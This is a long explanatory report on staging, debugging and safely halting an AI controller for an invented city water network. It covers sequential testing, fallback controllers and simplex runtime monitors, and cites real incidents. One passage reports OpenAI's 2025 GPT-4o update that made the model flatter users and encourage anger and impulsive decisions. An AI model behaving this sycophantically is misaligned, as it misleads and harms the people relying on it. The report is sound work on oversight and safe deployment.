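The city's gate of 3,000 hours without a serious fault is simple, but it can fail a good AI and pass a bad one. If one serious fault per 10,000 hours in a district were acceptable, an AI with exactly that fault rate would still fail the gate about one time in four by chance. An AI that averages one serious fault every 1,000 hours would pass after a little over two years on average if staff restarted the clock after each fault without fixing the underlying problem.

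Sequential testing deals with both problems. The city keeps a running comparison of two hypotheses and stops as soon as the evidence for one of them is strong enough. Take one fault per 10,000 hours as the good rate and one per 1,000 as the bad rate. After T hours and n faults,

evidence ratio = 10ⁿ × e^(−0.0009T).

The ratio is the probability of this record at the bad rate divided by its probability at the good rate. It starts at 1. Each fault multiplies it by 10, because the bad rate is ten times the good one, and each hour without a fault lowers it slightly. The city expands the trial if the ratio falls to 1/19 and withdraws the AI if the ratio rises to 19. These thresholds keep the probability of each kind of wrong decision to about 5 percent.

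With no faults, the AI passes after about 3,270 hours. A single fault lengthens the trial by about 2,560 hours, and the AI fails if a second fault occurs within the first 1,845 hours. The hour count doesn't reset after a fault, so an unreliable AI can no longer pass by running until it happens to go long enough without one.

### How far a clean record reaches

Passing the gate is limited evidence about how the next stage will go. By the rule of three, 3,000 fault-free hours in one district rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above one fault per 1,000 hours. That trial took 125 days. If the city then switches on all ten districts, they accumulate another 3,000 district-hours in 300 hours, or 12 and a half days. At the highest rate not ruled out, the city should expect three faults in that time.

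Running the same 3,000 district-hours in fewer districts would space faults out without lowering their expected number. At the expected rate, faults would come about 42 days apart on average in a single district but about four days apart across ten, which leaves much less time to diagnose one before the next. Using fewer districts would also limit how many could fail together from a shared cause.

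Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how much further operation a clean record can justify. They use "confidence bootstrapping" for a familiar cycle in which limited confidence permits limited operation, and a clean record then raises confidence, which permits more operation. They calculate the probability of completing a stated amount of further operation without a mishap, rather than trying to demonstrate an extremely low failure rate.

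Their simplest version needs two inputs. One is the amount of operation so far, all without a mishap. The other is P, the confidence that the system has no dangerous design fault at all, which has to come from earlier evidence such as verification. For everything else they assume the worst case. If the system is faulty and fails often, it would probably have failed already, and if it fails extremely rarely, it will probably survive the next period too. The worst case lies in between. The probability of no mishap is then at least the lowest value of

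[P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)x],

where k is the length of the next period as a multiple of the last, and x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived this long. With P = 0.92 and k = 5, the lowest value is just over 0.95, when x is about 0.7. A system in which engineers have 92 percent prior confidence can therefore run five times as long as it already has, with about 95 percent confidence that nothing will go wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this further amount of operation the confidence horizon.

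The table applies their results to the city after its 3,000 clean hours in one district, with a required confidence of 95 percent.

| Prior confidence that the system has no dangerous fault | Further district-hours | Time in one district | Time in all ten districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 15,000 | 625 days | 62.5 days |
| 90% | 9,000 | 375 days | 37.5 days |
| 82% | 3,000 | 125 days | 12.5 days |
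| 50% | 600 | 25 days | 2.5 days |
| 7% | 120 | 5 days | 12 hours |

If the ten districts get through their 37.5 days without a mishap, the clean record will be four times as long, and so will the next horizon. If the 90 percent prior confidence was justified at the start, the chance of ever having a mishap is at most 10 percent, however many stages follow.

A growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner. Bishop and colleagues describe five self-driving vehicles on a restricted site, such as a mine, that run for two years without a mishap. With k = 5, that record would cover the same five vehicles for another ten years. If the company instead starts adding ten vehicles a month, the record covers about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon from falling below 15.4 months. In a fleet that grows steadily from nothing, total operation rises with the square of time,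 so the horizon in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1 times the time elapsed. For k = 5, a year without a mishap supports roughly another year and a half.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

Almost everything in the table depends on the first column. Bishop and colleagues think one can plausibly be quite confident that a very simple system has no faults, but generally not that driving software that relies on machine learning has none. The same goes for the city's AI, for which the figure might realistically be close to zero. In the table's last row, 125 clean days in one district justify half a day of operation in all ten.

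The limiter, by contrast, is small enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, so 90 percent confidence in it may be reasonable. The second row of the table would then apply, but only to harm that the limiter prevents, such as an overflowing tank. It would not cover low pressure on a hill if the limiter does not check for that. A simple safety device therefore makes the operating record more informative, in addition to blocking bad commands.

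For more complicated systems, Bishop and colleagues replace "no faults" with "a failure rate below some very low limit". In one example, a company is 80 percent confident that its car causes at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and it requires 90 percent confidence in each expansion. It can then roughly triple its test fleet every month, from one car to three to nine. If it stops expanding at nine cars, the 13 car-months accumulated support another 4.3 months with that fleet. This approximation holds only for an early period, up to about 100 car-months in the example. After that, the small remaining failure rate begins to matter, and the company needs new evidence from simulation or verification.

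One mishap ends the calculation, because it proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable for early operation, because if the target is one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a strong warning. After enough driving, though, even an acceptably safe fleet will have an accident, so the method is no longer suitable.

Bootstrapping also has a more basic problem that better statistics would not fix. Residents of the first district bear the risk that the AI is worse than anyone thought, and a dangerous system will often run without incident at first. The city should therefore have an engineering argument that each stage is safe before that stage begins. For example, it might argue that the limiter prevents overflows and that the stored water gives staff several hours to respond. The stage then tests the assumptions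 behind that argument, such as whether staff respond in time.

### When the model or the conditions change

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same from the trial to the next stage. According to Bishop and colleagues, this is certain only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes. They expect the assumption to hold for machines in factories and mines, where engineers avoid changing safety-critical functions, but not for cars that developers upgrade frequently.

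Suppose the city installs a new version of its AI after the 3,000 hours. The new version may be better, but it hasn't run yet. If the city can show that the update cannot have made the system less safe, it can count the old hours, and any error will be on the cautious side. This is hard to show for a retrained model, because retraining can change its behaviour in situations that nobody meant to affect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research that uses evidence from before an update to assess the new version in this way, but that research also relies on assumptions about improvement or on prior confidence that the software is free of faults.

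The city can freeze the model during a stage while running its successor in shadow mode. An update then goes through the same stages as the original, though a small one may pass through them quickly. The EU trading rule is a weaker version of this, requiring firms to carry out further testing after a substantial change. Freezing the model also leaves known faults in place until the stage ends.

Conditions can change even if the software does not. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter performance. Three thousand hours is 125 days, so a trial of that length that starts in early May ends in early September, before the first frost.

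Expansion also changes the conditions. Nine of the ten districts were not in the trial, and a trial in one district gives the least information about how districts affect one another. Adding two districts before the other seven gives the city a chance to see some of these effects while most of the network still runs on the old controller, but it does not make the calculation valid.

### Staged access to general-purpose models

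AI developers also release their strongest general-purpose models in stages. In 2026, a new model from a leading developer may go first to the company's own staff and outside testers, then to selected organisations and later to the public. A developer can limit some capabilities, such as advanced help with hacking, to customers it has vetted.

This kind of staging resembles a canary release, except that it adds users in stages rather than machines. It can reveal misuse, requests the developer did not foresee, and faults that occur only once in many thousands of conversations. However, the early users are not a random sample. Vetted organisations have little reason to attack the model, so seeing few problems in their first month is weak evidence about what will happen when the public gets access.

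A utility that connects a widely used model to its equipment has to begin with replay, however many people have already used the model for other things. Giving users access to a model in stages does not test how it controls a plant, because each command to a pump changes the conditions for the next, while most conversations are separate from one another. The utility also needs a contract that stops the supplier from replacing the model in the middle of a stage. CISA and its partners advise operators to have vendors specify the conditions for disabling AI features and to keep control over disabling them.

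## How can a system be debugged while people depend on it?

To find and fix a fault, a programmer can stop an ordinary program, examine it and restart it as often as necessary. The engineers of the invented city cannot do this with the water supply. The best evidence about a fault, such as the numbers in the AI's memory and the current valve positions, is often in the live system. Restarting the AI may erase its memory, and changing the pumps changes the readings. But a faulty system may do more harm while engineers study it in operation.

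*Digital Forensics and Incident Response (DFIR) Framework for Operational Technology (OT)* (Salfati and Pease, 2022), a NIST guide to investigating cyber attacks on plants, describes the same conflict. Investigators want as much time as possible with the data, while the people responsible for the plant want it running again. The guide recommends collecting as much data as possible before an incident, using fast automated tools during it, and investigating in a laboratory afterwards. But data in the laboratory no longer changes, and a controller can be hard to understand without watching its signals live, so the guide also allows some investigation of a running plant under safety supervision.

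With an AI, part of the conflict is avoidable, because a halt only has to stop its commands from reaching the equipment. Staff can cut the connection and leave the program running, which preserves evidence in its memory that killing the program might destroy.

### The order of work

Staff should first contain the fault by cutting the AI off from the affected district or limiting what it can command. They should then preserve evidence by copying the AI's memory, recent inputs and outputs, exact version and settings. Next, they should restore service with the old controller or by hand. They can then take their time diagnosing the cause, repairing it, and verifying that the repair works and has not broken anything else.

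The order can change. Handing a district to the old controller may contain the fault and restore service in one step. If a hospital is losing pressure, staff should restore it at once, even though some evidence will be lost. Preparation might cut the time needed to copy the AI's memory from hours to a minute.

The draft NIST guide *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar order of steps for responding to three attacks on a manufacturing system. After an attack on an operator's console, the team disconnects the outside network, isolates the console and takes snapshots (complete copies of a machine's state at one moment). It later restores the console from a backup. In another scenario, the team isolates the local database of plant records and checks that a duplicate in the cloud still works.

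At first, staff may not know whether a problem is a malfunction or an attack. Malfunctions are much more common, but Salfati and Pease note that the early symptoms are usually similar. Treating every malfunction as an attack wears out the response team, but never suspecting an attack risks missing a real one. In Salfati and Pease's process, the control room and the security analysts share information from the first odd sign, and the case is escalated unless both agree that it is an ordinary fault.

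### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, tried to diagnose a software fault before containing it, and the firm lost over $460 million. The software was an ordinary automated system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American markets regulator, describes the incident.

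From 27 July, Knight installed new code in stages on the system's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the part of Power Peg that counted completed shares and did not retest the rest of the function. On the missed server, the flag therefore started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

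When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders set off millions of smaller ones. Within 45 minutes, Knight had traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Senior staff noticed unusual positions building up at the opening. They could have noticed the problem earlier, because the system had sent 97 automatic emails naming the error since about 8 a.m. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

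Staff then looked for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This restored the old code, which was safe only when orders did not carry the flag. Incoming orders still carried it, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

The damage kept growing until Knight stopped sending orders. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. The SEC found that Knight had no automatic block tied to its total exposure and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. It also concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident.

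### Recorders and replay

An event recorder continuously records readings and commands, like an aircraft's flight recorder. The city's recorder should store the AI's inputs and commands, the commands that the limiter blocked, and the model version in use. CISA and its partners also recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell its commands from a person's. Storage is rarely an obstacle. Eight-byte readings taken every second from 2,000 sensors take up about 500 gigabytes a year.

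Deciding what to record is difficult because it has to be done in advance. Data that nobody collected during normal operation will be missing after an incident, and old equipment may be able to record very little. Inaccurate clocks can also make events appear in the wrong order. If a tank level falls at 3:00 and a pump starts in response at 3:02, but the pump's clock is four minutes slow, the records will show the pump starting at 2:58, before the level fell. Salfati and Pease recommend putting all records on a single timeline and taking regular snapshots of normal operation for comparison.

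Engineers can replay the recorded inputs through a copy of the AI. If the copy gives the same bad command, they can change one reading at a time to find which ones affect it. The copy must start with the same version, settings and memory as the original, which is one reason to preserve them before restarting anything. Once the copy's commands differ from the original ones, the later records are less useful because replay cannot show what the copy's commands would have done.

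Engineers need many replays to check the repair of an intermittent fault. If the fault appeared in one replay out of 50, a single clean run afterward is almost no evidence that the repair worked. By the rule of three, engineers need about 150 clean runs to be 95 percent confident that the fault now appears less often than before.

### Comparisons, drift monitors and planted faults

Running a second controller on the same live data can also help narrow down the cause. If the previous version of the AI would have given a different command, the latest update may be the cause. If the AI, its previous version and the old controller all output the same wrong pump speed, the problem is more likely to be in the data they share. The comparison reveals only differences between the controllers, and it doesn't show which one is right.

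Some faults grow too slowly for anyone to notice. CISA and its partners warn of model drift, in which an AI becomes less accurate as it meets data unlike its training data. Sensors drift too, when their readings slowly move away from the true value. A drift monitor can compare a gauge with an estimate from nearby instruments and add up the differences:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k).

Here eₜ is the average difference on day t, and k is an allowance for ordinary error. The monitor raises an alarm when the running total S exceeds the limit h. Small random errors mostly cancel out, but a persistent error accumulates.

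Suppose a pressure gauge normally differs from the estimate by about 0.05 bar (one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure), and engineers set k = 0.025 and h = 0.25. If the gauge starts to drift upward by 0.01 bar a day, the alarm sounds on day 10, ignoring random noise, when the gauge reads only 0.1 bar too high.

With these settings, a healthy gauge with purely random errors causes a false alarm about once every 930 days. A city with 200 such gauges would have one roughly every five days. If each gauge drifts once in ten years, the city has a real case about every 18 days, so around four alarms in five are false. This is why CISA and its partners tell operators to compare false alarms with the rate of real problems. An alarm also shows only that the gauge and the estimate disagree, and the error may be in the estimate.

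Engineers can test whether alarms lead to action by deliberately causing a small fault (fault injection). For example, they might disconnect a gauge and see whether the monitor, the limiter and the staff respond. Doing this while the system is in service tests people and equipment together under real conditions, but it can also cause an incident. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. According to the SEC, one trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The city should therefore inject faults in one district at a time, with full tanks and extra staff on duty. Each false reading should expire automatically, and somebody should confirm afterwards that it has gone.

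### When the faulty part is learned

If the old controller starts a pump too late, an engineer can find the responsible line of code and change it. A trained model usually has no such line, because its behaviour depends on many numbers that training adjusted together. Engineers can often find the inputs that lead to a bad command but still not know which numbers to change. CISA and its partners list longer recovery times as one effect of this difficulty. The problem is smaller with simple models such as K-water's random forests, where an engineer can follow a decision through each tree, though there may be hundreds of trees.

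The same input can also produce different outputs. Developers usually build randomness into language models, so engineers who want to replay a decision also have to record the random choices. Most small control models give the same output for the same input, but the software and hardware that run any model can add variation.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. From 5 August 2025, some requests went to the wrong type of server. This affected about 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, until a routine change on 29 August raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour. In late August, a configuration error put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. At about the same time, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for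 a chip. The fault could remove the most likely next word from consideration.

Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like normal variation, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests had missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler bug came and went depending on which operations ran around it and whether debugging tools were on, and engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. They corrected the routing, and between 2 and 12 September they rolled back the other two changes, including on Sonnet 4 as a precaution. The routing fix reached the last outside platform by 18 September.

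In the spring of 2026, three separate changes to Anthropic's coding tool looked to users like one broad decline, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Two unrelated experiments made one of the bugs hard to reproduce at first, and finding its cause took over a week. Engineers found another cause by removing lines from the model's standing instructions to measure each line's effect. An instruction to keep answers short had lowered a test score by 3 percent. Anthropic had promised more sensitive tests after similar bugs in 2025, but its tests did not initially reproduce the new problems either.

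Retraining can add a fault while improving something else. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

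OpenAI's GPT‑4o update did well in standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday the sycophancy was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Detection took only two days, but around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

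After retraining, the city's AI might handle heat waves better but respond worse to burst water mains. Engineers therefore need to repeat every earlier test, including those that seem unrelated to the fault.

### Rollback, limits and retraining

| Response | Typical time | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | Minutes to a day | The fault came with a recent change | The old version no longer fits current conditions |
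| Put a temporary hard limit on commands | Minutes | Staff know which commands are harmful but not why the AI gives them | The limit hides the fault and stays too long |
| Retrain the model | Weeks, plus another staged activation | The model learned something wrong | The new version has new faults |

Rollback is usually the best first response to a fault that appears soon after an update, because it can work before anyone knows the cause. It can't help if the cause is outside the software, such as a worn pump. The city also has to keep the earlier version ready to run and check it against current equipment and settings, which Knight did not do.

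Staff could set a temporary limit that works whatever the AI computes, such as blocking any pump speed below 60 percent. OpenAI's overnight change was a weaker measure because it relied on instructions, which a model may not follow. A hard limit can also cause problems, since a minimum pump speed that protects the hilltop may overfill a tank lower down.

Temporary fixes can also outlast people's understanding of them. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a bug that made the most likely word go missing. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but its removal exposed the compiler fault it had been hiding. A temporary limit should therefore have an owner and an expiry date, and staff should log how often it blocks a command.

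Retraining is the slowest option and makes sense mainly when engineers have evidence that the fault is in the model. Even then, the city will need a rollback or a limit until the retrained model is ready.

### From a drifting gauge to a verified repair

Suppose the AI controls water pressure in a hilly district and keeps it at 3 bar at the hilltop. The gauge there begins to read too high, and the error grows by 0.01 bar each day. The AI holds the reading at 3 bar, so the true pressure falls at the same rate. Nothing looks wrong on the operators' screens, and the electricity bill even goes down a little.

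The drift monitor raises an alarm on day 10. The operator on duty has seen six false alarms in the past month and ignores this one. On day 30, engineers retrain the AI on the past month's records as part of their routine. By day 40, the true pressure is 2.6 bar and people in top-floor flats are complaining.

An operator cuts off the AI's commands to the district but leaves its program running. A script copies the program's memory, version and recent data. The old controller takes over and commands almost the same pump speed, because it reads the same gauge. The operator therefore sets the pumps by hand, based on the pressure at the pumping station, and service at the hilltop recovers. Nobody recalibrates the gauge yet, because that would erase the clearest evidence.

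A technician attaches a portable gauge, which reads 3.0 bar while the installed one reads 3.4. The records show a smooth drift and no unfamiliar commands, so an attack is unlikely. Engineers then correct the old readings and replay them through two versions of the AI. The version from before day 30 commands enough pumping, but the current version commands too little because it was trained on data that overstated the pressure produced at a given pump speed. Replacing the gauge alone would not have corrected the AI's error.

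The engineers replace the gauge, check that the earlier version of the AI still matches the pumps and settings in use, and roll back to it. They also mark the gauge's last 40 days of readings as unusable for training, because retraining on them would have taught the AI the same mistake.

To verify the repair, they replay the corrected records and repeat all the original tests. They then feed a slowly growing error into a copy of the AI that has no control over the pumps, and confirm that the monitor raises an alarm and that somebody goes out to check the gauge. The repaired AI runs in shadow mode for two weeks while staff compare the new gauge with the portable one. The city also now requires a technician to check the gauge after every drift alarm. At the rates given earlier, technicians will make about eight visits a month and find nothing wrong on about six of them.

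## What should take over when the AI stops?

When the pressure gauge in the hilly district drifted, an operator had to set the pumps by hand because the old controller read the same faulty gauge as the AI. Every halt requires something to replace the AI, and at some plants a bad replacement, or none, is more dangerous than the fault that prompted the halt.

### Escalators, process plants and railways

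Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes three kinds of stop that engineers and lawmakers worked out long before AI. (Perez, a law professor, adds a fourth for AI agents, which may run across several companies' computers at once.)

An escalator is simple to stop because anyone nearby can see the danger and press the red button. Stopping is generally safe, but an abrupt stop can injure riders. For routine stops, Washington's metro used a "glide stop" that slowed the steps to rest over 60 inches (about 1.5 metres).

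Trained operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a set order. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check, and cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. If the operators fail, automatic shutdown valves, relief valves and physical containment provide further layers of protection.

Railways need to coordinate stops across trains, because halting one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do. Under an 1898 rule book that Perez consulted, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, clipping small explosive charges to the rail to warn the next driver. On current trains, pulling the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, the train keeps going and the driver decides where to stop, because passengers can get out more safely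 at a platform.

The invented city's water network needs all three. Switching off one small pump is close to a simple stop. The treatment works has to shut down in sequence, because chlorine pumps that keep running after the water stops will overdose the water in the pipe. The ten districts share a main, so what one district does during a halt affects the pressure in the others.

### Three stop categories

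IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power.

| Category | What happens | A pump in the city |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power immediately | The pump coasts to a halt |
| 1 | The machine makes a controlled stop, then loses power | The pump slows down over two minutes, then the power goes off |
| 2 | The machine makes a controlled stop and keeps its power | The pump slows down and stands ready to restart |

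A category 0 stop works even if the machine's controls have failed, so it suits emergencies such as a worker's sleeve getting caught in a shaft. But on a long water pipe, a sudden stop can send a pressure surge through the network. A category 1 stop avoids the surge but relies on the pump's controls for another two minutes. A category 2 stop is convenient for a short pause, but a stray command could restart the pump, and the standard does not allow category 2 for emergency stops.

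These categories apply to the machine, and staff can choose separately how to stop the AI. They might cut off the AI's commands immediately while the pumps slow gradually or keep running under the old controller.

### Lac-Mégantic

On the night of 5 July 2013, firefighters in Quebec switched off a burning locomotive, and the train it was holding later ran away and killed 47 people. No AI was involved. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* explains how switching off the locomotive, a reasonable act, led to the disaster.

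The train was carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil. Its engineer parked it for the night on a slope at Nantes, just over seven miles uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. He set seven hand brakes and left one locomotive running, which supplied compressed air to the locomotives' air brakes. He then tested whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train, but he left the air brakes on, so the result was misleading. Investigators later calculated that the train needed between 17 and 26 hand brakes.

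After he left, the running locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and, following the railway's instructions, switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. The railway sent a track foreman who had no background in operating locomotives. He and the firefighters discussed the train with a traffic controller and went home. With the engine off, nothing replaced the air that was leaking from the brakes. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll, and it reached 65 miles per hour before it derailed in the town.

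The train also had fail-safe automatic brakes on every car, which apply when the pressure in a pipe running along the train falls. But this leak lowered the pressure by only about one pound per square inch a minute, which was too slow to trigger them.

The Board lists 18 causes and contributing factors, including a poor engine repair and weak supervision, so the firefighters' decision is only part of the explanation. But the case shows that a running machine may be keeping something safe without anyone at the scene knowing it. The same can happen with an AI. Suppose the city's engineers let the AI program pass tank readings on to the alarm panel because this was easier than laying a new cable. Anyone who shuts down the program three years later will also disable the tank alarms.

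### Defaults for valves and for permissions

A fail-safe valve usually has a spring that pushes it open or shut when the compressed air or electric current holding it in its working position fails. Some valves have no spring and stay where they are. According to Perez, shutdown systems in process plants commonly move the plant towards a safe state when they lose power or signal, though the main standard for these systems does not require it.

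Such a default can protect against problems that nobody listed in advance. In 2017, attackers planted malicious software in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers went into their failed safe state and shut the plant down, which led investigators to the software. The railway rules of 1898 applied the same idea to communication. A driver who ran over a detonator had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat that as a danger signal.

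In computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder similarly recommended in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that a system deny access unless a rule explicitly grants it. They reasoned that mistakes are inevitable and that this default makes them easier to notice. A legitimate user mistakenly left off a list of permissions will soon complain, whereas an attacker mistakenly left off a list of prohibitions gets in and may go unnoticed.

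The city needs separate defaults for the AI and the pumps, and the two can be opposites. The AI should lose its authority over the pumps whenever its permission lapses or the link that carries the permission fails. The pumps should usually keep running, because people need water. If a designer uses one "off" signal for both, the water supply will stop every time the AI's permission lapses.

### One flight plan stops two systems

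On 28 August 2023, a fail-safe default in Britain's air traffic control system prevented a possible danger but disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people. The system, run by the company NATS, was conventional software that prepares flight plans for controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes the incident.

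The failure began with a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software searched the plan for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace and selected the code DVL, which stands for Deauville in France. But DVL also stands for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which was the place the airline had listed. The aircraft therefore appeared to leave Britain long before it arrived. The software could not resolve this contradiction, so it disconnected itself to keep false data from reaching controllers.

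A backup system took over immediately. It ran the same software on the same type of hardware, received the same flight plan and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

Stopping was a defensible choice for the main system because the software could not determine whether one flight plan was bad or many, and false data could have endangered aircraft. The panel found no report of a safety incident resulting directly from the failure. The backup was the weak point because NATS and the manufacturer had meant it mainly for hardware failures, and its separate room and power supply did not protect against a software fault. The manufacturer agreed in hindsight that the design should not have let the backup receive a plan that had just stopped the main system.

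NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar. It told the panel that cost was the main obstacle to doing the same for flight plans. An AI operator must also choose whether to use different software for the backup. A second copy of the AI protects only against problems outside the AI, such as a failed server.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

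On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions or in the middle of them.

The cars were programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes the company as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock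 mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. There appears to be no independent count of how many cars stalled or for how long.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fleet has 300 cars, each of which requests help once in every ten minutes of driving, and five staff members who can each answer two requests a minute. When all 300 cars are driving, they send 30 requests a minute and staff can answer only 10. The queue grows until 200 cars are waiting and 100 are driving, because 100 cars send only 10 requests a minute.

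Stopping to ask for help is a reasonable default for one car that can't work out how to proceed on a quiet street, but when a whole fleet does it in a blackout, cars stop across the network without a plan. A post at Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car separately.

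Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). It also announced a software update to let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". The update should reduce the number of confirmation requests, but Waymo introduced these checks for safety, and with fewer of them a car will sometimes proceed when a person would have told it to wait.

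### The simplex architecture

Neither case had a simple, different and sufficiently capable replacement that could take over while the situation was still manageable. The simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, provides one. It combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simpler controller that engineers understand well, and a runtime monitor that switches control of the plant between them. In the city, these would be the AI, the old rule-based controller and a small new program.

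In a 2001 article, Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose normal flight control software was new and sophisticated, while a secondary controller used the older, simpler control laws of the Boeing 747.

In the city, each cycle would work like this:

1. The AI and the old controller both read the sensors and calculate a command.
2. The monitor works out the worst condition the plant could reach before a switch to the old controller could take effect.
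3. If the old controller could still keep the plant safe from that condition, the monitor lets the AI's command through.
4. If not, the monitor blocks the AI and sends the old controller's command to the pumps.

The old controller then keeps running the system until staff decide otherwise. If the monitor gave control back to the AI as soon as the tank level recovered, the two controllers might alternate every few minutes and wear out the pumps.

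The limiter in the city's staged trial blocked individual commands that differed too much from the old controller's choice. A simplex monitor can allow the AI much more freedom, including the use of unusual strategies, because it intervenes only when the plant is about to reach a condition that the old controller could not handle.

Engineers still have to verify the monitor, the old controller and the switch between them. This is much less work than verifying the AI, though the monitor is also software and can contain mistakes or be attacked.

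### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of conditions from which the simple controller can keep the plant within its safety limits, even under the worst demand and other disturbances the design allows for. It is smaller than the set of conditions that are safe right now. For example, a car travelling at 60 miles per hour ten metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time.

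Suppose the tank in the hilly district holds 1,200 cubic metres, and the city always wants at least 200 in it for firefighting. In the worst evening peak, residents use 300 cubic metres an hour for two and a half hours. In the quietest part of the night, they use 50 an hour. The pumps can supply at most 250 an hour.

Let t be the switching time in hours, from the moment the AI starts to misbehave until the old controller's commands take effect. It includes the time for the monitor to detect the problem and for the pumps to respond. The worst case for an empty tank is that the AI stops the pumps just as the evening peak begins. The tank then loses 300 cubic metres an hour during the switching time, and 50 an hour for the rest of the peak, when the old controller runs the pumps at full power. To stay above 200, the tank must start with at least

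200 + 300t + 50(2.5 − t) = 325 + 250t.

The AI can also do harm by running the pumps at full power on a quiet night. The tank then gains 200 cubic metres an hour until the old controller stops the pumps, so to avoid an overflow it must start with no more than

1,200 − 200t.

The monitor has to switch when the level reaches either limit.

| Switching time | Lower limit (cubic metres) | Upper limit (cubic metres) | Room for the AI (cubic metres) |
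|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 350 | 1,180 | 830 |
| 30 minutes | 450 | 1,100 | 650 |
| 2 hours | 825 | 800 | None |

With a switching time of half an hour, the AI can use a little over half the tank. If the level gauge could be off by 50 cubic metres in either direction, the limits move inwards to 500 and 1,050 cubic metres. If switching takes just under two hours, the limits meet, and no fixed level protects the city against both an empty tank and an overflow. A monitor that accounted for the time of day could do better, because the evening peak and the quietest hours of the night never coincide, but a faster switch would be simpler.

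Even with a fast switch, the limits are only as good as the worst case behind them. Suppose a fault makes all ten districts switch to the old controller at once. Each district asks for full pumping, and the shared main can deliver only 180 cubic metres an hour to the hilly one. With a half-hour switching time, the lower limit becomes

200 + 300 × 0.5 + 120 × 2 = 590.

The earlier limit of 450 would leave the district short when it most needs a reliable fallback. Engineers should therefore calculate the limits for a halt of the whole network, even though this restricts the AI more on ordinary days.

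### Where a monitor falls short

A stuck level gauge can defeat a monitor, just as it can defeat a formally verified safety program. The monitor should therefore compare the gauge's reading with other evidence, such as the flow into and out of the tank, and if they disagree, switch to the old controller, which will also need that evidence.

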